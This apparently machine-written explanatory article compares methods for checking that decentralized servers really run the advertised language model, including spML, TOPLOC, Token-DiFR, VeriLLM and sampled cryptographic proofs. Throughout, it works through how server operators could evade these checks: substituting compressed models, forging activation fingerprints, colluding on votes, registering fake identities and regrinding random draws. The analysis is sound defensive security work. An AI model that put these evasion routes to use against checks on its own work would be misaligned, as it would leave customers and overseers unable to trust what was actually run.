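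Varying the sampling rate with deposits makes sense because, in the first table, a server that can lose only 10 needs nine times as much checking as one that can lose 100. Reputation is harder to fit in because the theorem doesn't include it, but one way is to treat it as part of the fine. If a server that gets caught also loses future business worth another 100, the minimum rate falls from 1.1% to about 0.55% with a 10% colluding share. But a server that plans to leave the network has no future business to lose, so if its good record has earned it the lower rate, it can profit by cheating before it leaves.

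The traffic figures show that people used the service, but not how well the checking worked. The post omits the actual sampling rates, the number of mismatches and the fines collected, which readers would need to judge the checking.

Hyperbolic has also promoted PoSP beyond its own network, through EigenLayer. EigenLayer is a "restaking" platform, which lets people who have put up deposits to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same money to other services. Hyperbolic says that EigenLayer "now integrates PoSP" for those services, while EigenCloud says that it "is integrating" the protocol, which suggests the work is unfinished. Restaking could ease the deposit problem, because operators would not need to find new money. However, the integration concerns PoSP as a general method of checking, so it is not evidence that anyone runs spML for AI inference as the paper describes it.

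The need for spML also depends on who supplies the GPUs. Hyperbolic now works with specialist GPU clouds, which are identifiable businesses it can hold to a contract, so it has less reason to police them with deposits and random checks than it had with anonymous owners of spare GPUs. spML also has little to check when a customer rents a whole GPU and loads the model themselves. That customer needs to know whether the hardware is what the seller advertised, and repeating an inference on another machine doesn't show that.

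## When does the guarantee fail, and what do other methods do about it?

In the open network of the 2024 paper, honesty pays only while the assumptions behind Theorem 1 hold. Papers on the closest rival methods barely discuss PoSP itself. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) covers blockchain-based proofs of computation in one sentence of its literature review, and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) doesn't cite PoSP. Their objections are to re-running answers in general. Wang and colleagues argue that replication costs too much and that rational operators stop doing it. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that honest operators' GPUs don't reliably reproduce each other's results.

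### Honest servers can disagree

spML compares hashes, so one different word in a long reply looks the same as fraud. Honest servers produce such differences because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, because each step rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPU software orders its sums differently depending on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling at that moment.

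*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its top-ranked token, and produced 80 different replies. In the paper's own experiments, a provider and a verifier with the same random seed chose the same token more than 98% of the time. That rate is too low for hashes of whole replies to match reliably. If each token matched 98% of the time independently, two honest servers would agree on a whole 300-token reply about once in 430 attempts. Even at 99.9% per token, about a quarter of the replies would differ. Under spML, each difference would lead to a dispute, and a vote held on the assumption that somebody cheated could result in a fine for an honest server.

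One remedy is to make the arithmetic identical on every machine. Gensyn's *Verde* uses a software library, RepOps, to fix the order of floating-point operations so that honest machines with different GPUs produce the same bits. This works with spML's hash comparison, but only if every server uses the library. Karvonen and colleagues expect real networks to keep mixing GPU types and custom software, so the comparison needs to tolerate small differences.

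TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares the model's internal calculations instead of its text. For every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model, recomputes the values and accepts small deviations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect minor changes such as quantization. They also say a server can get around any fingerprint of this kind by writing the reply by other means, then running the right model over the finished text to obtain a valid fingerprint.

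Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes that gap by checking how the server chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. Since the shared seed fixes the noise, the checker can repeat the choice and measure how far the server's token falls below the highest total. A wrong model causes larger and more frequent shortfalls than the rare, small ones caused by rounding errors. The checker averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set on trusted hardware.

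With 300 output tokens, Token-DiFR separated 4-bit compressed models from honest ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999, so a compressed model's batch scored as more suspicious than an honest one in over 99.9% of pairings). When the server and verifier used different GPUs, it needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect all four faults tested on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had difficulty detecting a small increase in the randomness setting. Token-DiFR requires no extra work from the server. A variant that fingerprints internal values, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but can't check how the server chose each token.

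Tolerant comparison would bring back a problem that spML had solved, because server B would have to see A's reply to check it and could then approve it without running the model. A network that adopted Token-DiFR would need either a trusted checker or some proof that B had run the model.

### Cheats can agree

Identical arithmetic and shared seeds also help dishonest servers' answers match if they separately run the same small model. Zhang and Wang assume this doesn't happen, but their payoffs can be used to calculate when it would be profitable. Suppose the right model costs 1 to run and the small one 0.2, the reward is 1.2, the fine is 100, the network checks 1.1% of answers, and servers can't tell a check from an ordinary request. A server that switches to the small model then saves about 0.81 per user request, including its savings on checks. It loses 101.2, the reward plus the fine,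 whenever an honest server checks its answer or it checks an honest server's answer. If *h* is the share of honest servers, it loses an average of about 2.23*h* per request. Cheating is therefore profitable when *h* is below about 36%, meaning that more than about 64% of servers already run the same small model.

There is an equilibrium in which every server cheats, but a few lazy servers wouldn't lead the network into it, because each would lose money until most of the others had also switched to cheating. A shared default could start the network there, for example if a popular software package loaded compressed weights without telling operators. If more than two-thirds of the servers cheated, they could also win the vote that settles disputes and have an honest server fined.

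Telling servers when they are acting as validators would help. A validator would then risk 101.2 to save 0.8, so it would run the right model unless more than 99% of asserters were cheating. The trusted validators that Hyperbolic describes solve the problem more directly, since one cheating server never checks another. A network without trusted parties could instead publish a commitment to the correct weights and check every answer against it.

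### Someone else may pay more than the fine

The formula for spML's sampling rate covers servers that cheat to save computation. Theorem 1 is more general and can also cover a tampering server, although Zhang and Wang don't carry out that calculation. Let *G* be the outside gain from a false answer, such as a bribe. A cheat that escapes a check now earns *U*<sub>1</sub> = *R* + *G*, and one whose accomplice does the checking earns *U*<sub>2</sub> = 2*R* + *G*. With one validator, the theorem becomes

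*p*(*R* + *S* + *G*) − *C* − *G* > *pr*(*R* + *S* + *G*),

and so the sampling rate must satisfy

*p* > (*C* + *G*) / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S* + *G*)).

With *C* = 1, *R* = 1.2, *S* = 100, a 10% colluding share and an outside gain of 50, the network must check more than 37.5% of answers, compared with 1.1% without the outside gain. If a server runs the model properly and then edits the answer, it doesn't save *C*, but the required rate only falls to 36.7%.

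Even the 37.5% rate assumes that an attacker who is caught loses the gain, *G*. But Zhang and Wang tell users that they don't need to wait for a check, so a user might run malicious code before server B replies. If the attacker keeps *G* even when caught, the *G* in the denominator disappears and the required rate rises to 56%. With these values, no sampling rate can deter an attacker who gains more than about 90.

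The network can respond with larger fines, more checks or both. The following table gives the minimum fine in each case, assuming a reward of 1.2, a 10% colluding share and users who wait for any check to finish.

| Share of answers checked | Fine needed against lazy servers | Fine needed if a false answer earns 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 100 | 5,100 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 516 |
| 37.5% | 1.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.5 |

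When the network checks every answer, withholding payment is enough to deter a lazy server. A small fine is enough to deter even a bribed one, but the designer has to guess the size of the bribe.

Deterrence also works on average, which may not reassure someone relying on a single answer that has probably gone unchecked. SPEX, by Dallachiesa and colleagues, also distinguishes between guarantees for a single job and guarantees across many jobs. To catch lazy servers, SPEX records a job's intermediate results in a compact data structure called a Bloom filter, and the verifier recomputes a random selection of them for each job. An adversary can produce all the correct intermediate results and then report a false output, so the verifier guards against adversaries by recomputing the entire output for a random share of jobs, which gives a guarantee only for the jobs collectively. SPEX also assumes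 an honest verifier, whereas spML tries to give the verifier a reason to be honest.

For important answers, a customer could pay for a check every time and wait for the result. With spML this at least doubles the computation, so checks that need less computation matter even though spML's normal overhead is small.

### Deposits run out, and identities are cheap

Fines can use up a server's deposit well before it has skipped the work on thousands of requests. Suppose a server has a deposit of 100, enough for one fine, and skips the work on 100 answers that the network hasn't yet settled. At a sampling rate of 1.1% with a 10% colluding share, the network has a 63% chance of catching it at least once. On average, the server loses 63 from its deposit and about one in rewards, but saves 100 by skipping the work.

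Paying servers in arrears would fix the problem in this example. If the network held back the rewards for all 100 answers and confiscated them after any proven fraud, the server would risk 220 instead of 100, and its average loss would rise to about 139. VeriLLM makes a departing server wait before withdrawing its deposit, so it can't take the money while a dispute is pending. Both rules work only if the network also limits how many unsettled answers one deposit can cover.

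Fake identities raise the colluding share *r*. In a network with 1,000 independent servers, an attacker who registers 1,000 more controls half the total, and one who registers 9,000 controls 90%. The minimum sampling rate is 1.1% when *r* is 10%, 2.0% when it is 50%, and 9.9% when it is 90%. The attacker has to put up a deposit for each identity but gets the money back if nobody proves fraud. Choosing servers in proportion to their deposits removes the benefit of splitting one deposit among many identities, and VeriLLM's analysis allows for this weighting. *r* is then the attacker's share of total deposits, which a rich attacker can still increase. The network also can't observe *r*, so it has to set the sampling rate for the highest plausible value.

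### VeriLLM: reading is cheaper than writing

A language model has to write one token at a time because each depends on the ones before it. A checker already has the complete reply, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues use this shortcut too, and VeriLLM, from the company Gradient, builds a full protocol for decentralized networks around it.

1. A scheduler divides the model among groups of servers. In each group it uses a verifiable random function, whose draws anyone can check, to pick one server to produce the answer and several to verify it.
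2. The servers producing the answer sign and commit to their hidden states, the numbers passed from one part of the model to the next. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that fixes a long list of numbers and allows the server to reveal single entries later.
3. Each verifier processes the prompt and reply together and commits to its own final hidden state.
4. Another random draw selects entries for the verifiers to reveal. A blockchain program compares them with the original server's entries, allowing for rounding differences.
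5. The verifiers' majority decides whether to accept the answer. A rejected server can appeal once to a larger group.

Verifiers must commit before they know which entries the network will request, so a verifier that skipped the work is very unlikely to have the right numbers. This restores the protection against free-riding that a tolerant comparison would remove. The last group also checks that the model would have chosen the reported token, which makes it harder to pass off text from a smaller model.

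In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the selected thresholds detected 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. With spML's large fines, that false alarm rate would make honest servers lose money. If the network checked every answer and fined a server 100 for each false alarm, an honest server would pay an average of 1.9 in fines per request, more than its reward of 1.2. VeriLLM's example sets the fine at a third of the reward, which is possible because its network checks every answer.

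Wang and colleagues put the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference, which looks optimistic. In their latency figures, the verifiers' parallel pass takes 33 milliseconds and producing the answer takes 1,278, a ratio of 2.6%. The saving is probably much smaller on a busy server, because handling many requests at once makes writing answers more efficient. Karvonen and colleagues put the speed advantage of parallel processing at three to five times. At that ratio, checking a long reply to a short prompt would take between a fifth and a third as much computation as writing it, and each additional verifier would add the same amount again. This is still far less computation than running every request twice.

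Blockchain fees added about $0.0032 per task in the VeriLLM tests. Even at $5 an hour, a GPU costs less than $0.002 for the 1.28 seconds the answer took. For short replies from small models, recording the check could therefore cost more than running the model.

VeriLLM also relies more on honesty than spML does. Its proof requires more than half of all verifiers to be honest, while Zhang and Wang assume every server operator in spML is out for profit. If most verifiers ran the same compressed model, they could outvote the honest ones.

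### Checking against published weights

Two methods from 2026 avoid that problem by checking a server's work against a published commitment to the model's weights. Two cheating servers then gain nothing by agreeing with each other, and the customer doesn't need a second server.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) proposes checking one random path through the model. The server runs the model, commits to every internal value and sends the answer. The customer then sends a random number that selects a path from one output neuron back to the input, one neuron per layer. For each neuron on the path, the server reveals its value, the values feeding into it and the weights connecting them. The customer recomputes the neuron and rejects the answer if anything doesn't match. The server can't change its values to suit the path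 because it committed to them before the path was chosen.

Proving this takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for the cryptographic systems the researchers benchmarked against, though the proofs are larger. In tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, substituted models left detectable differences on all the paths tested. Three more elaborate attacks also failed, including one that took the right model's output, swapped its most and least likely tokens, and tried to adjust the internal values to match.

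The guarantee covers servers that run a substantially different model, and it depends on a random path reaching the differences between the two models. In the experiments, these differences tended to lie in the later layers, which is why the method follows a whole path instead of checking single neurons at random. A careful attacker might change very little. If they falsify one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a single path has at most a 0.024% chance of passing through it. Checking more paths raises that chance but makes the proof larger. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection against such attacks on language models as an open problem, and suggest pairing their checks with fines or repeated audits.

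They also offer a way to settle disputes that takes less computation than spML's vote. When two servers disagree, they narrow the computation down over several rounds to the part where their results first diverge, and a referee checks only that part. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so doubling the model adds about one round. The method requires at least one of the two servers to be honest.

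*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) replaces the spot checks with full cryptographic proofs of randomly chosen parts of the computation. Its method, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides the computation into chunks, 163 of them for Llama-2-70B. The server first commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, which the paper calls sealing. A random draw then chooses which chunks the server must prove. The server always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the customer's prompt and the answer. The customer can check the proof without the model's weights.

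On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. Combining 12 short requests in one proof cut the time per request from 99 seconds to 15, but all 12 then depended on the same random draw. For Llama-2-70B, with a context limit of only eight tokens, proving five chunks took 21 minutes and checking them took 46 seconds. The timings imply that running the model in the special arithmetic the proof requires took about 13 hours.

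The protection this gives depends on how the server cheats. The 70B test proved the first and last chunks and three others chosen at random. If half of the other 161 chunks were wrong, as could happen if the server substituted another model, checking those three would catch the fraud 87% of the time. If only one were wrong, the chance would be 1.86%, and reaching 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

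The random draw also has to come from someone other than the server, and only after sealing. A server that could generate its own draw would keep trying until the sample missed the false chunks. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong's prototype supports an outside source of randomness, but a network using it must build its own service to record each commitment and prevent retries. The prototype's cryptographic setup is for testing only, since whoever generated it could know a secret that lets them forge proofs.

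The proofs cover a fixed-point version of the model rather than the original. For TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of 334,705 test positions, so a customer could receive a valid proof for a noticeably different model. FlashProve, announced six weeks later, can prove an entire request of up to 1,024 tokens in about a minute, so there is little reason to prove only a sample of chunks for requests within its limits.
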